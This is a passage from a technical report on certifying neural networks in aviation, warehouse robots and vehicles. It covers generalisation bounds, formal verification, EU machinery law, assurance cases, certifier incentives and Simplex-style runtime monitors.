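EASA and Daedalean developed much of this process in a 2020 study of a visual landing system. A neural network takes images from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft and estimates the probability that a runway is in view and the positions of its four corners in the image. Conventional software then combines the estimates from successive images to guide the landing. Runway corners are precisely defined and surveys record where runways are, so labels are less ambiguous than they are for pedestrians, but nobody has a formula that identifies a runway from pixel values.

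The study therefore considered a mathematical guarantee of a different kind, called a generalisation bound. It limits the gap between a model's error rate on the data used to develop it and its expected error rate in operation. One classic bound depends on the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. For n training examples, the form that EASA gives is:

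gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The bound requires no definition of a runway, and it holds with probability 1 − δ if the training examples are an independent random sample of the inputs that occur in operation.

The left/right classifier from the railway example has a VC dimension of 1, because its threshold can label a single reading either way. With two readings, it can never call the higher one "left" and the lower one "right". For a neural network, it is generous to assume that d is no larger than the number of weights. With δ at 5 percent, the formula gives:

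| Model | d | Training examples | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1 | 1,000 | 10 percentage points |
| One threshold | 1 | 100,000 | 1.2 points |
| Network the size of an ACAS Xu network | 13,000 | 1 million | 26 points |
| Small image network | 1 million | 1 million | 83 points |

If the image network makes no errors in training, the bound guarantees only that it will be wrong less than 83 percent of the time. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 120 billion images, or nearly 400 years of video at ten images a second, and neighbouring images would not be independent. Drawing on the study, EASA concludes that the bounds for large models are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. Real networks usually do far better than the bound guarantees, because it has to hold for the worst model that training could have selected.

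EASA still requires quantified bounds, so for now developers have to rely on tests. For a fixed model and n independent test examples, a standard bound is:

gap < √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This bound does not contain d, so it does not depend on the size of the network. With 10,000 test images, the gap is at most 1.2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The guarantee is now a margin of error on a test result, and it depends on the same conditions as the railway assessors' calculation.

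EASA suggests adding such margins to a network's measured error rate before using it in the safety assessment. If the runway network misplaces a corner in 0.5 percent of test images, for example, the assumed rate with the margin would be 1.7 percent. The developers can then claim credit for software that smooths over isolated errors, though this software may not correct the errors when haze spoils many successive images.

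EASA also warns that these error rates are averages, which could hide a weakness at one airport just as SMIRK's average hid the construction worker. It therefore wants developers to look for parts of the domain where errors are concentrated, and either limit the system's use there or change its design.

This procedure differs from usual practice in aviation, which is not to assign failure probabilities to software. When the safety assessment is quantitative, EASA asks for a cautious estimate of how often each failure of the learned component occurs, which is close to what Braband and Schäbe proposed for railways. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

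### ForMuLA and the life of a bearing

In the ForMuLA project, reported in 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace looked for parts of learning assurance where formal methods could help. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life, in hours, of a mechanical part such as a bearing. Sensors measure vibration, software condenses the signals into indicators of wear, and the network bases its estimate on a recent series of these indicators.

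As with ACAS Xu, the inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can write some requirements formally:

| Property | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | A small change in the indicators, as from sensor noise, changes the estimate by no more than a stated number of hours | Proof around chosen inputs |
| Monotonicity | A rise in an indicator of wear never lengthens the estimated life | Proof around chosen inputs |
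| Expected range | Indicators within given limits produce an estimate within given limits | Proof for those limits |
| Accuracy | The estimate is close to the part's real remaining life | Tests on parts whose life is known |

Monotonicity is especially useful because it comes from engineering knowledge rather than from the training data. Suppose that a tiny network estimates life from a vibration reading v between 0 and 10:

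hours = max(0, 120 − 20v) + max(0, 5v − 40)

The estimate falls from 120 hours to 0 as v rises to 6, and stays there until v reaches 8. It then rises again, so a bearing with the worst possible vibration seems to have ten hours left. The training data may have included few bearings this worn, and a test set from the same source could easily miss the error. A verification tool would find it by comparing the estimates at 8 and 10. The tool could also prove that the network is monotonic for v up to 8, so engineers could restrict its use to that range.

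Collins also released networks of this kind as a benchmark for the neural network verification competition, and the 2026 winner settled every problem in that benchmark. Covering the whole operating domain is harder. A proof of stability around one recorded series of indicators does not cover a very different series. If a series contained 100 numbers and engineers divided the range of each in half, they would have 2¹⁰⁰ regions to examine. EASA's 2024 guidance calls formal methods promising for verifying robustness but limited, at that stage of research, to local evaluations.

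None of the proofs in the table shows that the estimates are accurate, since a network that always estimated 50 hours would satisfy the first two rows. To show accuracy, engineers need records of bearings that wore out.

### A cruise-level adviser in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications rather than general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results. They then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper, a document used to settle novel questions in a particular project.

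This precedent shows that an authority can accept a trained network, but it is a favourable case. The function is at level D, where DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor a trace from source code to detailed requirements, so the developers did not need the two methods that fail for trained weights. The older algorithm provides reference answers for any input they test, much as the table did for ACAS Xu. A runway detector at level C would need both methods and would have no such reference answers.

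EASA reports that it is already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which add to the ordinary rules for a particular product. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

### Evidence an applicant could offer

Neither regulator has published a complete list of the evidence it would accept. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA study meant to inform the FAA and industry standards, propose a minimum set for networks that engineers train on labelled data and then freeze, without claiming that it is comprehensive. It covers:

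- requirements for the function, its safety limits and its operating environment
- the choice of model and learning algorithm, and the model's complexity
- performance during development, after training and after conversion into an executable program
- the conversion itself and the program's integration into the component and the aircraft
- verification and validation of each of these, including coverage, formal analysis, and traceability where it applies

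Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a product of development together with a statement about it that somebody can check. For example, a file of test images becomes evidence when it is accompanied by the statement that the converted network found the runway in 9,990 of 10,000 specified images, because an assessor can run the test again.

EASA's guidance distinguishes properties of the model, such as robustness to disturbed inputs, from properties of the data, such as relevance and completeness, and distinguishes both from the component's effect on the aircraft. An applicant would have to show that the component performs its intended function and does not contribute to a dangerous failure. The altitude adviser might perform its intended function and still distract the crew by changing its recommendation every few seconds.

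The study does not determine how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality. An assessor could use it to notice that an application lacks evidence about data, but not to decide whether 10,000 images are enough at level C.

### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA is turning its guidance into formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds level 3 applications, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems based on explicit rules and knowledge). Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA (2026) describes this issue as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

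Industry is writing a detailed standard, SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, to accompany such rules. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International, reported that a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments and that the committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

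The draft standard covers supervised learning before deployment, up to level C in aircraft. Air traffic control has its own scales, and there the draft would allow software one grade more critical than EASA's 2024 guidance does. Unless the draft or the guidance changes, a developer could follow the standard and still have an application that EASA will not accept.

The committee's account of failure also leaves open how many errors a model may make. According to the presentation, a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and acceptance of errors. A runway detector that is wrong in 0.5 percent of images can be correct only if its requirement permits that error rate, so somebody still has to derive the permitted rate from the danger to the aircraft.

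EASA limited supervised learning to level C because experience is scarce and the agency lacks means of compliance for some difficult objectives at higher levels. It commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods for assessing data, generalisation and robustness, and has published the final report. Even so, EASA (2026) told aviation authorities in September that developers may find it difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements, as they do for conventional systems. It also warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little.

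## Warehouse robots, their safety certificates and EU machinery law

The maker of a warehouse robot usually assesses the robot itself or pays a private certification body to do it, whereas a public authority decides whether an airliner's software is acceptable. Some robots and cameras advertised as AI now have certificates, but these mostly cover conventional safety functions, and no published certificate appears to state that a trained model itself meets a SIL. A robot's network can still have an easier task than a pedestrian detector, because it may only have to measure distance.

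### A protective stop based on estimated distance

The second worked example in TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, is a driverless platform that carries materials around a warehouse. It has several safety functions, including an emergency stop and a speed limit, but only the protective stop uses machine learning. Cameras around the robot send images to a neural network, which produces a depth image in which each pixel holds the distance to whatever the camera sees at that point. Conventional software turns the depth image into a three-dimensional view and stops the motor if anything is too close. Existing standards cover everything except the network and its output. The network is at usage level A1 and in class II, like the pedestrian detector in the car example.

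If the network reports a distance of 2.6 m to a shelf that is 2.5 m away, anyone can find the error with a tape measure. Nobody has to define what counts as a person, because the robot should stop for a fallen box as well as for a worker or a wheelchair.

Engineers can derive the permitted error from the robot's brakes. Suppose that the robot travels at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 1.5 m/s every second. To stop, it needs:

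1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 m

If the network never overestimates a distance by more than 0.2 m, the software can trigger a stop at a reported distance of 1.4 m, and the robot will halt in time. Underestimates only cause needless stops. The safety requirement therefore limits how far the network may overestimate a distance and how often it may exceed that limit.

TR 5469 suggests measuring performance for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the whole data set. Good results at one level can hide bad ones at another. If 99.9 percent of the pixels in a 640 × 480 image are within the tolerance, about 307 are not. Those pixels could be scattered harmlessly over a wall, or they could be all the pixels that show a hand about 3 m away. TR 5469 also suggests defining in advance what counts as complete verification. A team that can stop testing whenever it likes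 might wait for a good run of results.

### From test cylinders to tolerances

TR 5469 leaves open how the network's performance relates to two existing standards for safety sensors. The older one, IEC 61496, covers devices such as light curtains, which stop a press when a hand interrupts a beam. According to a February 2026 draft standard in iTeh's *Varnost strojev* (2026), IEC 61496 gives clear guidance, but only for particular sensor technologies under typical indoor conditions, and for objects that represent parts of an adult's body by their shape and reflectivity. A tester might, for example, hold a cylinder as thick as an arm in the beam.

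The cylinder avoids the problem of defining a person. It works for a light curtain because any opaque object, such as a cylinder or an arm, interrupts the beam. A depth network may lack such a physical guarantee and judge distance partly from cues it learned in training, such as where an object meets the floor. It could therefore measure a cylinder correctly and still misjudge a man on a ladder.

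The other standard, IEC TS 62998-1, is a technical specification from 2019 that the 2026 draft would turn into a full international standard. It covers newer sensors such as radar, combinations of sensors, and use outdoors or around children. According to the draft, sensors in public places may also have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* describes an early application of the specification to a scanner from the sensor maker SICK that has to work in fog, rain and snow.

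The draft defines measurement accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to the true one, and measurement uncertainty as the spread of the values. It sets a minimum coverage probability, which in measurement science is the probability that the true value lies within the stated margin. For example, if 990 of 1,000 readings of a box 2.5 m away are between 2.3 and 2.7 m, the estimated coverage for a margin of 0.2 m is 99 percent. Sensors that only detect whether something is present must reach a minimum decision probability instead. The draft also limits how often environmental influences may make a sensor lose its ability to detect.

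Pedestrian detection lacks numbers like these. The specification links its performance classes to SILs and to the performance levels of machinery standards but, as BSI notes, deliberately not to the sensor types in IEC 61496. A developer therefore can't convert a result under one standard directly into a grade under the other. Someone also has to choose the scenes for the measurements, and a network with 99 percent coverage in one warehouse may do much worse in another with glass doors and a polished floor.

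Some manufacturers can avoid using the network. SICK sells a time-of-flight camera, which measures how long light takes to return from an object. It is rated SIL 1 and has a protective field of up to 4 m. Dark clothing and bright sunlight can affect such a camera too, but engineers can calculate these effects from the physics of light.

### What published certificates cover

exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), for an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, is a useful example of what a certifier signs. It states a safety function, which is to detect people, body parts and hazardous objects in a protective zone if they are larger than the sensor's detection capability. It names one hardware version and one software version. exida attests systematic capability SC 2, meaning that Sonair's design process met the requirements for SIL 2. It also attests performance level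 (PL) d, the second strictest of five grades in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1.

The certificate gives a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ undetected dangerous hardware failures an hour, or about one every 760 years, which is within the SIL 2 band. The rate doesn't include cases where a working sensor fails to detect a person. For systematic errors of this kind, exida relies on the design process. The certificate mentions no learned component, and a certificate for a neural network in the same format would have no entry for how often the network fails to detect people.

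Certificates for robots often cover only the software that keeps the robot within limits. TÜV SÜD's *Certificate No. Z10 116233 0003 Rev. 01* covers the "Safety Core for Robot Applications", embedded software from the German company Agile Robots. Its functions include an emergency stop and limits on speed, torque, power and force. Another certificate published by Agile Robots covers many of the same functions and gives the level as SIL 2 and PL d. Programmers can specify such functions precisely. If the manufacturer added a neural network to plan the arm's movements, the certificate would still be valid for the limits but would not cover the plan.

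Announcements are often vaguer than certificates. Mobile Industrial Robots (2023) reports that TÜV Rheinland certified 13 safety functions on two of its transport robots under ISO 13849-1, so buyers at least know that the certificate applies to particular functions. China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026) reports that the humanoid robot AGIBOT A3 Ultra has certificates for electrical, mechanical and functional safety, but doesn't identify the functions. Werner's *Safety Certification for Fenceless, High-Speed Industrial Robot* reports that Mantis Robotics advertises "Physical AI" in a robot arm certified under ISO 13849-1 and the robot standard ISO 10218-1. Neither article explains whether any certified function depends on a trained model.

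The closest thing to a certified network is NeuraSafe, a camera sensor from the Czech company Invanta that uses AI to detect people near machines. A robot can slow down when the sensor finds someone in an outer zone and stop when the person enters an inner one, so missing someone is a failure of the safety function. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a SIL 1 certificate under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, and called the product the first certified camera sensor of its kind. The Czech trade paper Technický týdeník attributes the certificate to TÜV. Neither source explains how the assessors examined the trained model, or whether the certificate covers it separately from the hardware and the conventional software.

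Statistical evidence for SIL 1 could conceivably be gathered. The railway assessors' calculation requires about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for a continuously operating function. Invanta had sold more than 70 of its earlier NeuraSmart cameras, and 70 cameras running around the clock would reach that total in about six months. But somebody would have to check for people the cameras missed, and the calculation's other conditions would also have to hold. A buyer should ask whether the product's assessors had such evidence or relied on the development process.

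Another certified AI camera has no stated SIL. The German construction industry's accident insurer, BG BAU, certified the camera in March 2025 under its own test principles, according to LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI camera officially GS-certified*. LUIS Technology describes the product as "safety ready" and the camera's communication with the vehicle as functionally safe, though the camera could still transmit a wrong result. The company's work on the AI models anticipates standards that don't exist yet.

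Certifiers are cautious. exida's *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes a strategy, still in development, to certify "some ML models in some applications". The strategy would include a statistical estimate of the model's performance. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Trusted AI* (2023) presents testing and certification for safety-critical machine learning, but such a certificate need not include a SIL. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS is building a prototype of AI person detection for robot cells. It calls the safety of AI components an open issue and has asked certification authorities for feedback.

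### The ExamAI project's alternative to SIL tables

If SIL rules don't fit these robots, certifiers could instead use assurance cases, the structured safety arguments that car manufacturers already use. The German ExamAI project proposed this approach. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains the proposal and reports how experts received it.

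They argue that SIL tables assume fairly simple safety functions. A robot that can only make an emergency stop needs to detect whether something is in its way. A robot that steers around a worker also has to predict where the worker will go and what may be hidden behind a shelf, and each prediction adds assumptions about the warehouse. Committees could write new SIL tables for machine learning, but the new measures should be as effective as the old ones at the same SIL. Nobody can check this, because existing standards never state how effective their software measures are.

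Adler and Klaes also doubt that learned models can reach the failure targets. They compare the SIL 4 limit for low-demand functions, at most one failure in 10,000 demands, with typical misclassification rates of between one in ten and one in 1,000. Machinery never needs SIL 4, but a warehouse robot would miss the SIL 2 target even at the lowest of these error rates. If it encounters people ten times an hour and overlooks one in 1,000, it fails 0.01 times an hour, which is 10,000 times the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour.

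Under the proposal, developers first have to show that they avoided learned models as far as reasonably practicable. The maker of a warehouse robot, for example, would have to explain why a time-of-flight camera was not good enough. They then reduce the consequences of errors, for instance with plausibility checks. For each remaining model, they argue that they have reduced the probability of dangerous errors as far as reasonably practicable, and that the result meets a target. Showing that it meets the target still takes a numerical estimate, so assurance cases don't remove the statistical problem.

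The method can also expose assumptions that might otherwise appear only in a supplier's manual and not in its certificate. An infrared sensor, for example, detects workers only if they are warm enough and their clothing doesn't hide the heat. The supplier would include this assumption in its own assurance case, and the robot's maker would have to show that it holds or restrict what workers may wear. After delivery, the maker would monitor whether the assumptions still hold, which may also reveal unforeseen situations.

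The project discussed the proposal with people from industry, the German accident insurers, and workplace safety and standards bodies. Their main concern was the lack of objective criteria for accepting an assurance case. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same conclusion about the same case, but a procedure for reviewing cases doesn't set the criteria for accepting them. According to an earlier review that Adler and Klaes cite, techniques for calculating confidence in an argument don't solve this, because nobody has shown that they are reliable enough for decisions about critical systems.

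Companies were also concerned about trade secrets, because an integrated assurance case requires suppliers, manufacturers and operators to share their arguments. If a supplier withholds its part, people who might find a mistake in it can't review it. Checklists can be faster and cheaper than an assurance case, and few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to write or audit one.

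ExamAI recommended trial environments for the approach, public support for writing standards, and closer cooperation between safety engineers and AI researchers. These measures could give assessors the experience they lack.

### When EU law requires an outside assessor

Manufacturers can often choose whether to involve an assessor, but EU law makes one compulsory for some products. The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces it on 20 January 2027. The regulation explicitly counts software that performs a safety function as a safety component. It divides products into three groups:

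| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Safety components and embedded systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning for safety functions | Always a notified body |
| Other products on a list of higher-risk machinery, including devices that detect people | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
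| All other machinery | The manufacturer |

Harmonised standards are European standards that give a product a legal presumption of conformity. For a robot with an embedded learning system, the notified body has to examine only that system, so the manufacturer can still assess the wheels, battery and emergency stop itself.

It is unclear whether the depth network in TR 5469 belongs in the first group. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and the network stops learning before the robot goes into operation. On a literal reading, a frozen network doesn't evolve, so its maker could avoid the compulsory examination. But the phrase "partially self-evolving" and the reference to machine learning suggest a broader reading, in which behaviour learned in training is enough to qualify. This reading seems better suited to the danger, since a frozen network can fail to detect a worker just as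 easily as one that is still learning.

If the narrow reading prevails, the result depends on how the manufacturer sells the network. A network sold as a separate sensor for detecting people would be in the second group, and would need a notified body unless harmonised standards covered it completely. The same network built into a robot that isn't on the list could be in the third group, where the robot's maker assesses it without a notified body.

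The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under one of the listed EU laws, including machinery law, and that law requires an outside assessment of the product. For such products, the existing assessment also covers the Act's high-risk rules, which include requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, so no second assessment is needed.

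The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Negotiators also debated exempting machinery from the Act's direct requirements, so robot makers should check the amended text before planning for both laws. The Machinery Regulation's rule on self-evolving systems takes effect before either date.

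### Assessing one's own system

A manufacturer that assesses its own product still has to produce evidence, and doing so can improve the product. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used a catalogue of questions from the research organisation Fraunhofer to assess a network that recognises emotions in faces, originally part of an interactive film installation. At first they lacked the data to check whether it worked equally well for people of different ages and ethnic backgrounds. They obtained better data, retrained the network, and improved its accuracy and documentation. Testing the network revealed problems that a document review could have missed.

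The researchers then judged that the improved version met the criteria for reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six areas. They had found medium risk in other areas too, but openly acknowledge that they left these out for lack of time. The omission did no harm in a study of the certification process. A manufacturer with a delivery date might be tempted to do the same, but an outside assessor could refuse to sign until the missing areas were complete.

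Autischer and colleagues conclude that their self-certification doesn't establish legal compliance. The AI Act lets providers of emotion recognition systems assess themselves only if they follow harmonised standards, and in January 2026 these were still incomplete. Without these standards, a notified body could have to carry out the assessment, but the researchers point out that certification bodies would also lack objective criteria.

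### What an independent assessor can add

IEC 61508 requires more independence at higher SILs, but the manufacturer usually pays the assessor, even when the assessor is a separate organisation. exida offers advice, training and certification for machine learning. This gives its staff relevant experience, but also a commercial reason to approve methods they have recommended. Certifiers also have reason to promise speed. According to 财联社's *德企TÜV SÜD与埃森哲联合英伟达推进物理AI安全认证 生产设施投产时间有望提前30%* (2026), TÜV SÜD and the consultancy Accenture announced in October 2026 that they were using Nvidia technology to speed up independent certification of industrial automation, which could let factories start production up to 30 percent sooner.

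Accreditation is meant to keep such interests in check. An accreditation body examines the certifier against ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products. DAkkS (2024), the German accreditation body, lists the kinds of functional safety work for which it accredits TÜV SÜD Rail. Buyers can check such a list for the service they want. exida states that its accreditation doesn't yet include its machine learning scheme, although it plans to add it.

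Accident insurers have a different incentive. BG BAU, which certified the LUIS camera, also pays for workers' injuries in the construction industry, so it could lose money by approving a bad product. An institute of the DGUV, the umbrella organisation of German accident insurers, tests and certifies safety controls, including those on robots. This incentive makes an insurer more careful, but it doesn't give it a way to assess a neural network.

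Assessors also need more access than they would for a light curtain. If the manufacturer chooses all the test images, an assessor who repeats the calculation will get the same result, including any bias from that choice. To test a depth network independently, the assessor would need to run it on new scenes and check its training data for missing conditions. Trade secrets can obstruct both, as the ExamAI workshop warned.

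A certificate can also lead others to check less. SAFELOG's *TÜV testing for mobile transport robots* (2023) explains that an inspector in the United States would normally examine a newly installed robot in detail, but if the robot has a certificate from a recognised laboratory, the inspector only checks that the certificate exists. This saves the customer time and is reasonable if the certificate covers everything that matters for safety. If the certificate covers the brakes but not the network that triggers them, nobody outside the company may ever examine the network.

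The lack of an agreed criterion also makes it easier to find a willing certifier. Suppose that five certification bodies interpret the rules differently, and each would approve a doubtful network with a probability of 30 percent, independently of the others. A manufacturer that can try all five will find at least one approval with probability:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

EU law makes this harder for compulsory examinations. Applicants have to declare that they haven't submitted the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies have to inform one another of certificates they refuse. These rules don't cover voluntary certificates, such as TÜV SÜD's for Agile Robots.

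Even without an agreed criterion, an independent assessor can find factual errors, such as the wrong limit in SMIRK's results table. An assessor could also confirm that a depth network stays within 0.2 m in 99.9 percent of new scenes, but would then have to decide whether 99.9 percent is enough. Notified bodies may receive such applications from January 2027, and later applicants may cite their first decisions until a harmonised standard sets the required percentage.

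## A perception network behind a formally specified monitor

An assessor may not have to judge whether a network is good enough if a simpler program, the monitor, can override it in time to prevent harm. Developers can then leave the network unproved and specify and prove the monitor, much as Airbus does with its flight software. Whether this solves the problem depends on what information about the world the monitor needs.

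### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design in 2001 as the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple verified controller can take over, and switching logic selects which one is in control. Sha's student Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

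In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program cannot be verified, but a slow one has been. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, delete or change items, then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow one does the work, so the output is always correct.

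Checking a controller's command is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is correct. Sha's switching logic therefore rejects a command only if it might leave the simple controller unable to recover. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the limits of a second controller based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747.

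Engineers have to prove that faults in the complex controller can't corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs in time, and that it works despite every fault they have assumed. They don't have to prove anything about how the complex controller behaves. A Simplex proof therefore remains valid after developers retrain or replace the network, unlike the closed-loop proofs for ACAS Xu, which applied to particular networks.

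### When it is still safe to switch

The complex controller may keep control until the next check only if the simple controller is guaranteed to be able to recover at that check, whatever the complex controller does before then.

Suppose that a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a parked lorry, and that the simple controller can only brake. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 5 m/s every second. To stop, the car needs:

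20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

It may seem that the logic should switch when the gap reaches 50 m. But suppose that it checks the gap every 0.1 seconds and that the network can accelerate the car by 2 m/s². At a gap of 50.5 m, the logic would leave the network in charge. By the next check the gap could be 48.5 m and the speed 20.2 m/s, from which the car needs 50.9 m to stop. It would hit the lorry at about 5 m/s. The logic therefore has to add the distance the car could cover before the next check to the stopping distance from the highest speed it could reach by then:

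2.01 + 20.2 × 0.5 + 20.2² / (2 × 5) ≈ 52.9 m

If the gap is larger than this, the car will still have room to stop if it starts braking at the next check. Otherwise the logic brakes now, and the previous check ensured that the car has room to stop. As long as the car starts far enough away, it never hits the lorry.

The proof assumes that the lorry stays still, that the guard measures the gap correctly and that the brakes work as specified. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 3 m/s², the threshold would be about 80 m. A guard designed for wet roads would therefore interrupt the network much earlier than necessary on dry ones. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this problem for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their system works out the region from which a safe controller can recover in the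 current context, and switches between several such controllers to give the network more freedom.

Shielding is a less drastic alternative. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a shield can reject or modify individual actions without taking control away from the network. In the example, the shield might block acceleration but let the network keep steering.

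### Giving the guard the whole SIL

Morikawa and Matsubara argue that developers can treat the learned component as not safety-related if the guard is sufficiently independent. The guard then takes on the SIL the component would have had.

IEC sets four conditions for leaving an ordinary control system outside the safety-related system, which Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* reproduces. Developers must:

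- assume that the control system fails dangerously more than 10⁻⁵ times an hour
- demonstrate that it does no worse than they assumed
- determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes
- keep it separate from and independent of every safety-related system

The first two conditions suit a neural network, because developers can assume a high failure rate. If they assume that the network overlooks an obstacle once in 100 hours, about 300 hours without a miss would support this at 95 percent confidence, compared with three million hours for a SIL 2 claim. The guard would then be needed far more than once a year, so its target comes from the hourly column of the SIL table, and it has to meet the tolerable accident rate by itself. If the tolerable rate is one collision in five million hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, the guard needs SIL 2, even if the network overlooks obstacles ten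 times as often.

The independence condition is more demanding. In lecture slides on safety systems, Rausand counts a layer of protection as independent only if it demonstrably has no potential common cause of failure with any other claimed layer. For plants that combine control and safety systems, The 61508 Association (2023) wants separate documents, verification and test procedures, and preferably separate engineers. If both programs run on one computer, developers can prevent interference between them with techniques from an annex to IEC (2010). Separate software isn't enough if the guard and the network share a camera, because mud on the lens can blind both.

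A small guard also makes formal proof practical. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) places formal proof in the top grade of an informal three-grade scale of rigour, and recommends using the highest rigour available for SIL 4.

The arrangement works only if the monitor has something safe to switch to. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains that safety functions are usually added on top of ordinary control, but that functional safety also covers control functions if safety depends on their continuous operation. A warehouse robot can simply stop in an aisle, but an aircraft has to stay in the air, so its guard must be able to fly it.

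TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, favours an architecture that tolerates failures over one that relies only on improving the AI. When a monitor switches to a backup, the system must be able to reach a safe state despite its inertia, as in the braking example. The technical report also describes supervision functions, or "safety cages", which keep the AI's output within limits. Fixed limits are usually unsuitable for moving systems, because accelerating is harmless 200 m from a lorry but dangerous at 50 m. If the limits are too tight, the AI behaves like the limiter and the developers gain nothing by using AI.

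A guard may not be enough to satisfy the classification scheme in TR 5469. A network that affects how often a safety function has to act is at usage level C, where the scheme has no adequate methods for class III technology. The developers could argue that the network belongs at level D because the guard's SIL no longer depends on how often the network fails, but an assessor might not accept this.

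### Formal rules for a pedestrian detector

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, applied a monitor directly to perception. Their framework, FAME, is for cases where a network gives a confident wrong answer and nothing signals an error. Engineers write rules in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for how measured quantities should behave over time. A tool translates the rules into a small program that monitors the network's inputs and outputs. When the network breaks a rule, the program can trigger a separately verified fallback, such as an emergency stop.

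In the test, any object that the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead had to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of images. A pedestrian in view for 20 images had to score above 0.8 in at least 18 of them. In one run, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the score fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images, which set off the monitor.

Yang and Wang ran the pedestrian detector YOLOv4 in the driving simulator CARLA, in 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed the safety requirement in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures, or 93.5 percent. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios. It used less than 0.1 percent of the processor time the network needed, and less than 1 MB of memory.

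The low computing load is impressive, but the sample is small. Two misses in 31 failures show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the monitor misses fewer than about 19 percent of failures, which is not enough for SIL 1.

In both misses, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it knows which figures are pedestrians, but on a street the monitor would have to recognise pedestrians itself.

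The original rule has the same weakness because it applies only to objects that the network has classified as pedestrians. If the network does not classify a man in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, the monitor has no score to check.

Yang and Wang suggest pairing a network that performs a function at ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level, with a monitor verified to a lower level such as ASIL B. Their proposal would be more convincing if the monitor didn't depend on the network's labels and confidence scores.

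### Two rules for a robot arm

The problem lies in the rule's inputs rather than in the logic or the generated program, as two rules for the robot arm with the 250 mm/s limit show:

| | Speed rule | Person rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The speed is always between −250 and 250 mm/s | Whenever a person is within 1 m, the speed is between −250 and 250 mm/s |
| Inputs | Speed from sensors in the joints | The same speed, and whether a person is within 1 m |
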